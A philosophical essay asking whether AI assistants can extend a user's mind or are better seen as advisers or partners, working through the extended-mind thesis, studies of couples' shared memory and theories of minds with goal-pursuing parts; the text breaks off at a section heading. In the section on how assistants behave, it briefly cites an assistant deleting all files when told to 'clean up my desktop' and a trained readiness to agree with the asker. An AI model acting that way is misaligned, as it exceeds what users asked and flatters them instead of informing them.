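# Whether goal-directed, opaque AI can be part of a user's mind or is better understood as a partner

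## What does it mean for something outside the head to be part of a mind?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that a person's mind can include things outside the body. On this view, a notebook or a slide rule is as much a part of its owner's thinking as a piece of her brain tissue is, if she relies on it in the right way. *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), gave the thesis its name and its best-known example, a man with a notebook.

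Unlike a notebook, a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, produces text of its own. People now use such programs to remember, to write and to do research. In the lecture *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?*, Chalmers considers whether, and under what circumstances, these systems can extend a human mind. The alternative is that they stay outside it, as an adviser or a colleague does. The answer may matter in practice. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If an assistant is part of its user's mind, a company that retrains it may therefore be interfering with the user.

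Philosophers still dispute whether Clark and Chalmers are right even about the notebook. Asking whether AI can be part of a mind means assuming some version of their thesis and working out what follows for a device very unlike a notebook.

### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking up what he needs. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays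 the same role for him that memory plays for her.

One could instead say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads the page. Clark and Chalmers reply that this would add the same step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does without explaining anything more, just as nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. Since the two men's beliefs differ although their brains are the same, at least some of the belief must lie in the notebook.

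The example rests on a general rule, now known as the parity principle. According to this principle, if part of the world does something during a task that we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers lead up to the principle with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind's eye, but only about 100 with a button, plus about 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. If a brain implant did the same rotation, it would count as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

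The Tetris case concerns the process of working out an answer, while Otto's case concerns a standing belief. An assistant can play either role, and the tests that suit one may not suit the other.

For belief, Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's reliance on his notebook, the trust conditions for short:

1. Constant use: where the notebook bears on what he is about to do, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
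2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: when he finds an entry he accepts it without further thought.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, because people may also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The fewer conditions a case meets, the less well the word "belief" fits. The internet as a whole would probably fail several of them, but certain files on a person's own computer might pass, and another person could in principle serve the same role as the notebook. They also ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook, but decline to give a general answer. The same question arises routinely with an assistant that writes and revises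 its own notes about its user.

Clark later cut the list to three conditions, dropping past endorsement. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, an essay by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who oppose the thesis, includes his version. In it, the user should not normally subject the information to critical scrutiny, as she would other people's opinions. Adams and Aizawa object that easy access is an odd condition for a pencil, since a mathematician who does sums on paper is not getting information out of the pencil. A milder conclusion is that the conditions suit things that store information and need some adapting to fit things that help produce it.

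### Part of a process, or an influence on it

The debate depends on the distinction between cognitive extension and scaffolding. In cognitive extension, something outside the body is part of a person's thinking. Scaffolding is outside support that helps a person think without being part of the thinking. The entry on 4E cognition (a family of views on which thinking depends heavily on the body and its surroundings) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difference by comparing a car's motor with its fuel. The motor is part of the car. The car also needs fuel to run, but the fuel is not part of it, and a car with an empty tank is still a car.

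There is dispute over exactly where to draw the line between scaffolding a mind and extending it. On the strict definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a thing is part of a process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world. Some defenders of extended cognition find that too rigid and count a thing as a part when it and the brain continuously change each other. In the entry's calculator example, the classification can depend on the task. Pen and paper help with ordinary sums with large numbers, and a calculator helps more, but the entry counts both as scaffolds. It counts the calculator as extending the mind when the task is finding the logarithm of a large number, which most people cannot do at all without one.

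Adams and Aizawa warn against inferring that something is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. The nerve cells that end at a muscle are closely connected to it and trigger its contraction, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa use this point against the extended mind thesis as a whole, though one can accept the warning without rejecting the thesis. If someone talks to an assistant all day and thinks differently as a result, the assistant has influenced their mind, but this does not yet show that it is part of their mind. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) cites research on YouTube videos and talks which suggests that vocabulary typical of ChatGPT has entered people's own speech. The paper treats this as a kind of incorporation, and perhaps it is, but the person is not using the program when they speak. The borrowed vocabulary does not make ChatGPT part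 of the person's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense, just as a teacher is not part of a former pupil's mind because the pupil still uses the teacher's phrases.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that whoever disrupts a system with which people actively reason owes them a justification in proportion to the loss, whether the system is part of their minds or only scaffolding. That seems right, and it makes the distinction matter a little less. The distinction still matters, though, because the size of the loss may well depend on whether the company has taken away part of a person's mind or a support for it.

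### How an AI assistant comes to behave as it does

Everything in Otto's notebook came from Otto's pen. An assistant's behaviour has several sources, and its user controls only some of them.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect, clean and filter text; according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the datasets behind leading models contain an immense number of examples from across the internet. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After very many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text and has learned habits as well as facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects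 what a system tends to do, as well as what it can do.

A program that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score candidate answers, a second model is trained to predict their ratings, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly. The ratings can also come from a machine, such as a model that grades answers against written principles or a program that checks whether code runs. Raters need some idea of what makes a good answer. *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* (Willison, 2024) notes that the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, served as a guideline for this kind of training.

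Together, the two stages give the system trained dispositions, which are stable tendencies in its behaviour that come from training and that the user did not choose. Examples would be a habit of drawing cautious conclusions and a readiness to agree with whoever is asking.

Companies also steer the model through written instructions that accompany a conversation and that the user often does not see. OpenAI ranks the sources of instruction in what it calls a chain of command. Its own rules come first, then those of the developer (a firm that builds a product on the model), then the user's. Most of the rules are defaults that people further down the chain can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to make fun of him, a request that should generally prevail over the default against abuse. A request for help with a bomb should not prevail,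 because it conflicts with a hard rule that neither users nor developers can override, whereas Otto can write whatever he likes anywhere in his notebook.

An AI system's memory is usually stored separately from the model. Software saves notes about the user or indexes her documents, and when she asks something, it picks out passages that look relevant and passes them to the model with her question. The model's weights don't change. This store is the component that most resembles Otto's notebook, except that Otto writes and looks up the entries himself.

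Tools let the system act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to search the web or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to process. If this cycle repeats many times, the system becomes an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps with little or no contact with the user between them. Its errors then affect things outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

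Because an AI system has so many components, "the AI" is ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of machine cognition differ in their unit of analysis, which may be the model, the system around it or the wider environment. The system in use is the natural unit for the question of extended minds, because people rely on an assistant that has their documents and answers when they type, not on the model's stored parameters alone.

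Otto's notebook differs from that system in two ways. It is a passive artifact that stores and displays information but selects and pursues nothing, whereas an assistant has leanings shaped by other people's choices. Otto can also read every line that bears on where he will walk, but an assistant's user cannot inspect the calculation over billions of numbers that produces its answer. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right, and such opacity comes in several kinds.

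The user also cannot predict an assistant's output. Otto may have forgotten what the page contains, but he knows that it will be what he wrote. An assistant can give two different answers to the same question, because the software usually chooses among probable continuations partly at random. The quality of its answers varies too. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international report, describes the finding that general-purpose models could excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects. Particular failures like this may disappear with the next model, but the difficulty of predicting where a model will fail is likely to last longer.

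These differences from a notebook are not enough to show that an assistant can't be part of the mind. The parity principle compares an outside process with what goes on in a person's head, and much of that is also hidden from her and sometimes surprises her.

### Three models and one policy analyst

On the first model, the assistant is part of the user's mind, and some of what it does is the user's own thinking. On the second, it is an adviser or testifier, an outside source whose statements the user weighs or accepts because the source made them. On the third, it is a partner, a separate agent that works with the user towards a shared aim.

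*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) defends the first model for AI that runs in the background of a person's scheduling, messages and choices. It argues that such a system can go from modelling her cognition to being part of it if she and the system adapt to each other, the system performs the same function as the cognition it models, and it is causally coupled with her. These criteria omit automatic endorsement, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) regards as the main way in which teams of humans and AI go wrong. On this view, a person who uses AI well checks its output, so the AI does not meet Clark and Chalmers's third condition and is "consulted, not extended". This is close to the adviser model, but the paper prefers a looser notion of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic endorsement.

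Some papers use the word "partner" for something nearer to a part of the user's mind. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) calls AI a "cognitive partner" based on conditions adapted from Clark and Chalmers. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) calls language models partners in reasoning while denying that they have goals or mental states. A partner in the stricter sense must at least be goal-directed, meaning that it adjusts its methods to reach an outcome. Being goal-directed does not by itself imply having desires or consciousness.

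Mara, an invented policy analyst, gives the three models something to work on. She is writing a briefing on rural bus fares, and she uses one assistant in three ways:

- (a) She asks what she concluded about fare caps last spring, and the assistant retrieves passages from her own notes.
- (b) As she writes, it completes her sentences and suggests arguments. One keystroke accepts a suggestion, and on a busy morning she accepts a good many.
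- (c) She sends it to find out how other countries pay for thinly used routes. It searches, reads, drops some leads and follows others, and an hour later it returns a report.

*Doom Researching* (2026) grades the use of AI in research by how much judgement the researcher hands over. The scale runs from retrieving a reference, through summarising literature she has not read, to determining what she should think. Mara's uses do not fit this scale neatly. Use (b), which looks like a mere writing aid, may determine more of her argument, a few words at a time, than the report in (c) does.

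The trust conditions fit (a) best. Mara wrote the notes, believed them when she wrote them, and can reach them in seconds. But the conditions fit the passages better than the assistant's choice of passages. The assistant ranks her notes by standards she has never seen, and if it leaves out the page on which she changed her mind about fare caps, she will write the briefing as though she still held her old view. She is then in something like Twin Otto's position, even though no entry in her notes is mistaken.

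In (b), the suggested sentence did not exist until Mara began to type, so she cannot have endorsed it earlier, and the fourth condition is not met. Tetris is a better comparison than the notebook, and so is another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, the Scrabble player who rearranges her letter tiles to help her think of a word. They count the rearranging as part of her thought. Mara and the assistant interact as quickly as the player and her tiles, but the assistant can propose both a sentence and a reason for using it, which the tiles cannot do.

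In (c) there is no loop, because Mara has no contact with the work for an hour. The report contains claims that are new to her, from sources she has not read. She may believe all of it, as people often believe what a colleague reports. If the assistant is ever an adviser or a partner to her, it is in (c), and if it is ever part of her mind, it is most likely in (a). Use (b) is much harder to classify.

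## Can another person be part of your mind?

People relied on other people to remember things and work things out long before they had software. A spouse or colleague has her own goals, others can't observe her thinking directly, and she sometimes says things nobody expected. An AI assistant differs from a notebook in much the same ways, so if another person can be part of someone's mind, these differences alone don't prevent an AI assistant from being part of it too.

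Clark and Chalmers see no reason, in principle, why one person's mental states could not consist partly of another's. They suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. This would require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Other relationships might meet this standard in a single area. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and a secretary or accountant might hold beliefs on other subjects.

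Clark and Chalmers apply a stricter standard in an earlier passage about Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose memory is only weakly linked to the rest of her thinking. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information easily. But if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it, they would be more reluctant to call it a belief. By the same standard, a husband who reaches an answer only after his wife coaxes it out of him probably didn't believe it beforehand.

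### A coach who forgot names

Clark and Chalmers give one real example, in a footnote. John Wooden, a former basketball coach at the University of California, Los Angeles, went with his wife Nell to 36 Final Fours in a row (the Final Four is the closing stage of the American college championship). He rarely remembered names, so Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. Suppose a man walks over, Nell murmurs his name, and Wooden uses it to greet him. Did Wooden know the man's name before she spoke?

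The first condition is constant use. Otto's notebook goes everywhere with him and covers everything, whereas Nell covers names at events she and Wooden attend together. Clark and Chalmers allow for short interruptions, since Otto showers without his notebook. The test is whether the information is there when he needs it. Wooden would fail if he often met these people without Nell, but he seems to pass at the Final Four.

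Access is in one way easier for Wooden than for Otto, because Nell can see that Wooden is stuck and supply the name before he asks. But it depends on her attention. If she is deep in conversation with someone else, he has to interrupt her or bluff.

Automatic endorsement seems to be the easiest condition for a long marriage to meet. A man whose wife has given him hundreds of correct names has no reason to question the next one.

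Past endorsement requires that a person accepted the information earlier and that the record exists because they did. Wooden may well have satisfied the first condition by knowing the man's name for a minute or two when they first met. But he doesn't satisfy the second, because Nell remembers the name from hearing it herself, not because her husband accepted it. If she met the man on her own, Wooden satisfies neither condition.

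On Clark's shorter list, which leaves out past endorsement, Nell therefore has a fair claim to be part of her husband's memory for names at basketball tournaments. This is a very small extension of his mind, but Clark and Chalmers expect the notion of belief to apply less and less as cases move away from Otto's. Nell's choice of whom to point out is a harder case, because the trust conditions fit it less well than they fit the names she supplies. The same was true of Mara's assistant when it chose passages from her notes.

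### What couples remember together

The psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term "transactive memory" for a system that two or more people share to take in, store and retrieve information. No one has to store everything, as long as each person keeps a rough directory of what the others know. If one partner pays the bills, the other doesn't need to remember what the electricity cost, only whom to ask. People fill in the directory by agreeing on who does what and by noticing who is better at a subject or who heard a piece of news first.

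Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the idea on 59 dating couples who had been together for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner, and others with a stranger from another couple. The experimenters told some pairs who was to remember which subjects, such as food or history, and gave the other pairs no such instructions. Each pair then studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined item, without talking and expecting to be tested together. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, the experimenters separated each pair and asked both people to write down as many of the underlined items as they could. A pair scored a point for every item that at least one of them recalled.

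When the experimenters didn't assign subjects, couples scored 31.40 on average and pairs of strangers 27.64. When the experimenters divided the subjects between the partners, couples fell to 23.75, while strangers scored 30.14. (The article later gives slightly different averages for the strangers, with the same pattern.) Wegner and colleagues infer that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, and that the imposed one disrupted it. Couples had also agreed on which partner knew more for an average of 5.52 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 expected from guessing.

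The couples' advantage over strangers was modest, and Wegner and colleagues call it "not particularly robust". The harm from assigning subjects was clearer. Without assigned subjects, individuals in couples also remembered more than individuals paired with strangers (18.90 items against 16.31), so couples did more than divide the list between them. But partners could not ask each other anything during the test, so the experiment did not test anything like Otto looking something up in his notebook. It is evidence that a partner influences what a person commits to memory. Testing whether one partner can use the other's memory as their own would require a study in which couples talk.

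For *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (2018), Barnier, Harris and colleagues visited 39 couples at home in Australia. The spouses were 68 to 90 years old and had been married for 49 years on average. At the first visit, two experimenters tested husband and wife at the same time in separate rooms. Each had to learn a list of 24 words, name the countries of Europe, and give the first names and surnames of mutual friends and acquaintances. A week later, the couples did the same tasks together.

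Two people nearly always remember more than one, so psychologists use a stricter comparison. They pool what the two people recalled separately, count each item once, and ask whether the pair can match this total when they recall together. Strangers usually can't. Psychologists call the shortfall collaborative inhibition, and it is greatest when people recall things freely, in whatever order suits them, because then their ways of searching their memories are most likely to differ. The results for the married couples depended on the task:

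| Task | Separate answers, pooled | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, first attempt | 13.81 | 11.92 |
| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.51 | 20.43 |
| Countries of Europe | 26.56 | 29.79 |
| Mutual friends | 30.85 | 47.64 |

On their first attempt at the word list, the couples did worse together than apart. By the fourth attempt they no longer did worse together, and on the countries and friends tasks they did better together. When the researchers retested 32 of the couples two years later, they found much the same pattern. Couples who had gained most from working together in the original study tended to gain most again, on every measure except the first attempt at the word list.

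The figure for friends is remarkable, but it probably overstates somewhat how much the couples gained from working together. All of them worked alone first, so by the joint session they had already practised listing countries and friends. Each spouse also had four minutes to think in the joint session and only two when alone. Some of the 17 extra names may come from the practice and the added time. How the couples talked also seems to have mattered, since on the friends task those who organised their search out loud ("Let's start with my work people and then we'll do yours") tended to gain more. Their scores on an intimacy questionnaire did not predict the gain on any task.

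Other studies of long-term couples are similarly mixed. *Remembering together* (Fradera, 2014) describes a review by the psychologist Celia Harris and colleagues, in which couples listed fewer of their shared holidays together than apart. But the joint sessions produced many anecdotes that had not come up when the partners were alone, and a series of prompts could bring back a forgotten name, such as the title of a musical. *Reaping what they sow* (Barnier, Priddis and colleagues, 2014) found that 20 long-married older couples recalled more details of particular events together than alone, while 20 young couples, who remembered plenty of detail either way, did not. *Going episodic* (Harris, Barnier and colleagues) contrasts two research traditions that have reached different results. Laboratory psychologists measure a group against its estimated potential, while researchers on ageing look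 at whether a spouse's cues help an older person with everyday memory tasks. A wife may well help her husband remember even if the two of them recall less together than their separate memories combined.

The closest research to Otto's case is an earlier study that Barnier and colleagues cite, in which people with Alzheimer's disease recalled more details from their own lives when their spouses prompted them. But the memories were in the patients' own heads, and the spouses helped to retrieve them, much as the psychotherapist helps Lucy. This help is very valuable scaffolding. The Woodens' case is different because the name was in Nell's head all along.

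One could reply that this requires a spouse to behave too much like a notebook. Sutton, Harris and colleagues brought the psychology of joint remembering into the philosophical debate. Their 2010 paper, *The psychology of memory, extended cognition, and socially distributed remembering*, starts from the idea that inner and outer resources can combine into one system because they have different strengths. On this approach, the fact that a wife prompts and argues, while a memory merely delivers information, does not rule her out as part of her husband's mind. That seems a fair correction to the parity principle, but it leaves open how to tell whether the couple forms a combined system or the wife is only helping her husband remember.

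### Shared plans and shared rules

Some philosophers draw the boundary much more widely. In *The socially extended mind*, Gallagher (2013) defends a liberal version of the thesis, on which thinking extends into a person's dealings with others, including institutions and their norms and practices, in ways that the notebook examples miss. *From Notebooks to Institutions* argues that relying on an institution differs from using an object, because an institution contains many other minds and a person can rely on them only if shared rules make them predictable. A lawyer who consults a law book is doing more than looking something up, because the book belongs to a practice whose rules bind her and everyone else in it.

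The remark about rules is useful because it explains how people can depend on strangers. The wide boundary is harder to accept. A lawyer thinks with the help of the legal system, but it would be odd to say that her mind contains every judge in the country. Defenders of extended cognition call this worry cognitive bloat. Lyre (2018), in *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality*, tries to answer it by specifying what must link one person's thinking to another's.

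Lyre's example is a book that Cindy and Bert publish together. Cindy does the layout and Bert reads the proofs, and neither needs to know the details of the other's work. Lyre takes his conditions from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it is for two people to intend to do something together. Cindy and Bert each intend that they publish the book, because the other does too and by way of individual plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Lyre argues that people who meet these conditions are linked closely enough for each one's thinking to extend into the other's, so that Cindy's thinking includes Bert's plans for his share of the work, and vice versa. He points out that if Bert rearranges his work so that the book takes 12 months instead of 10, Cindy's belief about the schedule changes, and so does her behaviour.

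That last step is weak. Cindy changes her behaviour when she hears about the delay, which is how news affects anyone. A commuter changes her plans when the railway changes its timetable, and the railway's planners are not part of her mind. As Adams and Aizawa warned with nerves and muscles, a close connection between two things does not make one part of the other. Lyre's own general standard is that the outside connection should be about as close as those among the parts of the original system, and two people who each leave the details to the other fall well short of that. His conditions describe a good partnership, but he has not shown that one partner is part of the other's mind.

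However, Lyre's account depends on the other person's attitude, while the trust conditions require only that Cindy trust Bert. If Cindy is wrong about Bert's good intentions, the two share no intention, so according to Lyre, neither one's thinking extends into the other's.

### Refusal, deceit and caution

A notebook can get lost, but it can't refuse to help. Nell could refuse to name a man she disliked, or give her husband the wrong name as a joke.

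Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry about Otto, that someone might steal his notebook. They reply that a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain, or she might drink too much, and these possibilities don't stop her from having beliefs. The same reply works for a wife who could lie but never does, and in practice she may be much safer than a notebook.

Even so, Nell's refusal to share a name differs from the theft of Otto's notebook. The theft impairs Otto's memory, but Nell's still works, and she is within her rights to keep the name to herself. Her husband has a claim on his own memories but not on her thoughts. A defender of the extended mind can accept this and reply that it concerns what spouses owe each other, while the thesis concerns the role information plays in guiding what a person does.

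Deceit raises a more awkward problem. Twin Otto's mistaken address is in his notebook before he looks, so his false belief can be located there. Suppose Nell knows the man's name but decides on the spot to give a false one. Before she speaks, the false name isn't stored anywhere, and the true one is in her memory, where it will not guide anything her husband does. If part of Wooden's mind is in Nell, it has to be something like her readiness to tell him what she believes, not just the beliefs themselves. Clark and Chalmers suggest that it is her beliefs, and the difference is easy to overlook because the two go together in an honest marriage.

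Another objection is that other people have their own interests, and some would gain by misleading us, so it is sensible to stay on guard. In his shortened list, Clark uses other people's opinions as his example of something we scrutinize critically. If we have to guard against what other people say, we can't accept it automatically, so on this view they can't be part of our minds.

The best reply is that people can check a source without checking every statement. Wooden may have tested Nell's memory for names early in the marriage, found it excellent, and stopped checking. He may also rely on her only for names, as a diner relies on the waiter only for meals. *From Notebooks to Institutions* suggests that shared rules can partly replace long acquaintance when people don't know each other well. A source can also be part of someone's mind even if they remain somewhat cautious about it. Lyre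 notes that even Otto's notebook entries have to fit reasonably well with his other beliefs. If Inga is his best friend and an entry says they are always fighting, he ought to question it, just as people question memories that don't fit what they believe.

This answers the objection for a spouse on a narrow subject, but not for most other people or for subjects on which spouses' interests differ. Wooden can accept a name from Nell automatically and still consider whether to believe her account of a quarrel between them.

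### His mind, or the couple's?

If a couple has this trust, they may form a mind that belongs to them jointly rather than extending each partner's own mind. Tollefsen (2006), in *From extended mind to collective mind*, argues that the extended mind thesis makes room for collective minds. People resist the idea that a group could have mental states because they think that minds are in heads, and groups have no heads. This objection fails if minds are not confined to heads. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, also treat group cognition as a special case of the extended mind. They review research on memory and problem solving and conclude that groups, as well as individuals, have certain cognitive capacities.

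Tollefsen's argument removes an obstacle to group minds but does not show that any particular group has one. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* asks whether people who solve problems together produce cognition at the level of the group. Wilson (2005), in *Collective memory, group minds, and the extended mind thesis*, warns that writers on collective memory often conflate quite different claims. Lyre follows Bratman in explaining joint action through each individual's intentions rather than a merged mind, and holds that the boundaries of individual minds expand and contract with the task.

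The answer may differ from case to case. When partners prompt each other until they recall the title of a musical, they do together what neither could do alone. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* describes such exchanges as cross-cueing. It is natural to say that the couple remembered the title, and that they remembered the long lists of friends in the same way. But in the lobby only Wooden is stuck, and the name matters because it explains what he does next. If anyone's memory is extended there, it is his. So although the studies of couples recalling things together are the best evidence that people can remember jointly, they support the idea of an extended individual mind less well than the footnote about the Woodens does.

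If we enlarge the individual so that Nell's memory for names is part of her husband's mind, and his memory for old basketball scores is part of hers, each of them seems to be part of the other. This isn't a contradiction, because the claim is only about some of their states. It would be one if each had to contain the whole of the other. Two firms can share a warehouse and remain two firms, and Lyre describes Cindy and Bert in much this way, as two extended people who overlap.

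The overlap means that one memory can belong to two people, so when Nell forgets a name, Wooden has forgotten it too. This is less strange given Wegner and colleagues' suggestion that when a relationship ends, each partner loses what the other knew and suddenly has to be the expert on everything the other used to handle. The overlap also has limits. If Nell gets some of her names from a sister, that sister doesn't become part of Wooden's mind, because he can't reach the sister's memory the way he can reach Nell's.

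### From a spouse to an assistant

If Nell can be part of her husband's mind, an assistant's goals, hidden processing and surprises are not enough to exclude it from its user's mind. The assistant would still have to be as available and dependable about Mara's notes as Nell is about names. It would also follow that a system can be both a partner and part of its user's mind. Lyre imagines a future brain implant that is itself an AI system, "an instant and inside cooperating partner". He suspects it would extend its owner's mind as another person does, not as a notebook does.

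If Nell can't be part of her husband's mind, the implications for assistants depend on why. Perhaps she is excluded because her thoughts are already hers and can't also be his. That reason wouldn't apply to a system with no thoughts of its own, so a machine could be a better candidate than a wife. Perhaps she is excluded because she is entitled to refuse. An assistant has no obvious entitlement to refuse, although the company that runs the assistant can withdraw it. If the reason is that her interests may differ from her husband's, it matters whether an assistant, or the company behind it, has interests that differ from the user's. If the memory really belongs to the couple, an assistant would have to be enough of an agent to be half of a couple. Anyone who excludes Nell simply because she pursues her own aims needs to show that nothing inside Wooden's head does the same.

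## Are minds already made of parts with goals of their own?

Several theories in psychology and philosophy explain an ordinary mind by dividing it into parts that each pursue goals. If any of them is right, something can have goals of its own and still be part of a mind. But the theories mean different things by "part" and "goal", and they don't all support a claim about AI equally.

### Homunculi that get stupider

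Philosophers call a part of a mind a homunculus (Latin for "little man") when they describe it as if it were a small agent with its own task. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the word first referred to the miniature people that thinkers in Aristotle's tradition placed inside embryos to explain where adults come from. That leaves open where the miniature people come from, and explaining a mind with homunculi has a similar weakness. Suppose someone explains how Inga sees a painting by saying that a little man in her head looks at a picture of it. We then need to explain how he sees, and if the answer is a still smaller man in his head, the explanation never ends. The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked such explanations by describing a little man who ties a person's shoes by following a rulebook.

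The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi in 1960, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later gave the defence its best-known form, in a passage quoted in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018). Dennett's model is a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She first divides the job among a few fairly intelligent subsystems, such as one that remembers and one that evaluates. She then divides each of these into several less clever ones, and keeps dividing until the remaining tasks are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. Because each generation of homunculi is stupider than the one before, the regress ends at tasks a machine can do without another homunculus inside it.

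William Lycan, another philosopher, named this strategy homuncular functionalism. (Functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is its causes and effects, not the material it consists of.) His own illustration is face recognition, which Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out in detail. Suppose Inga sees a friend in the museum lobby and says his name. In Lycan's story, four homunculi produce the name between them:

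1. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or straight on.
2. An analyser turns the features into a code suited to that view.
3. A librarian compares the code with others in memory and, if one matches, reads the name tag attached to it.
4. A public relations officer takes the name and instructs a motor routine to say it.

None of the four can recognise a face alone. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that codes each square. The scanner consists of a light meter and something that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter works because certain chemicals react to light, and nothing at that level resembles a little man. Lycan made up these details to show what an explanation without a regress would look like, and real face recognition need not work this way.

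The librarian is goal-directed in a modest sense if it searches another part of the memory when the first search fails. The scanner is barely goal-directed, and the chemicals aren't at all. Even the librarian has no aim that could interfere with recognising faces, so the parts in this example have tasks but not agendas of their own.

Johnson also objects to Lycan's treating the face recogniser as an entity at a higher level of nature than its neurons, as a cell is at a higher level than its molecules. Johnson thinks it is more like a gene, which is a stretch of DNA described by what it does, not a further object built out of that DNA. If Johnson is right, "the librarian" may only be a way of talking about what many neurons do together, and one couldn't isolate and examine it. Engineers, by contrast, can identify an assistant and run it without Mara. The face recogniser is therefore a poor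 model for a part that could also exist separately.

Dennett eventually decided that he had underrated neurons. In a 2017 book he regretted having pictured them as obedient clerks and wrote that they play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles". He now placed the mindless machinery inside the neuron, among its proteins. Gessell and De Brigard cite recent biology in his support. For example, a neuron can influence a whole circuit by releasing chemicals into the surrounding space, whereas in older models it only fired or didn't fire at a specific target. They infer that the best description of a neuron may have to mention its goals. If so, the parts of a mind don't become steadily less intelligent as they get smaller. The evidence shows that neurons are complicated, but it leaves open whether they pursue goals.

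### Parts that want different things

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, allowed for real conflict. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a vast society of simple, mindless processes that he calls agents. (They are much simpler than today's AI agents.) The theory grew partly out of his and Seymour Papert's attempts to make a robot arm build with children's blocks. In a child at play, an agent called Builder stacks the blocks, and another, Wrecker, has the goal of knocking them down. Both work under a larger agent for playing, which itself competes with agents for eating and sleeping. If Builder and Wrecker conflict for too long, the agent for playing weakens relative to its competitors, and the child wanders off to eat. Wrecker is still part of the child's mind even though it works against Builder.

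In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes adults in a similar way. He uses the term "limited warfare" for bargaining between parties who have some incompatible goals and some shared ones. One of his examples is a person who wants today to stay sober tomorrow night, but will want to get drunk when the time comes. She doesn't want to become an alcoholic at either time.

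Ainslie explains such changes of mind by the way people discount the future. In the simplest version of his formula, the present value of a reward is its full value divided by one plus the delay, here in days. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drink is worth 60 to her when she has it, and a clear head a day later is worth 100. Today, the drink is one day away and worth 60/2 = 30, while the clear head is two days away and worth 100/3, or about 33, so she plans to stay sober. Tomorrow night, the drink is worth the full 60 and the clear head only 100/2 = 50, so she drinks. If she discounted at a constant rate per day, the passage of time alone could not reverse her preference.

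She can still hold out if she takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later nights. If she expects to make the same choice on all seven nights of the week, then on the first night seven drinks are worth about 156 to her and seven clear heads about 172, so she prefers to stay sober even with a glass in front of her. *Breakdown of Will* describes the will as this kind of bargaining among interests that prevail at different times, rather than as a separate organ that overrules them.

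This is a better precedent for conflict than the face recogniser, since the two interests have different goals, but a worse one for separate parts. Ainslie's account doesn't require two centres in the brain with opposing goals, and his interests are more like one person at two times than two components. His other examples of limited warfare include trading countries, rival merchants, and a couple who disagree about whether to spend their holiday in the mountains or at the shore. Since the same pattern of bargaining occurs both within a person and between people, finding it between Mara and an assistant would not tell us whether the assistant was part of her.

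### Is it a mistake to say that a part has goals?

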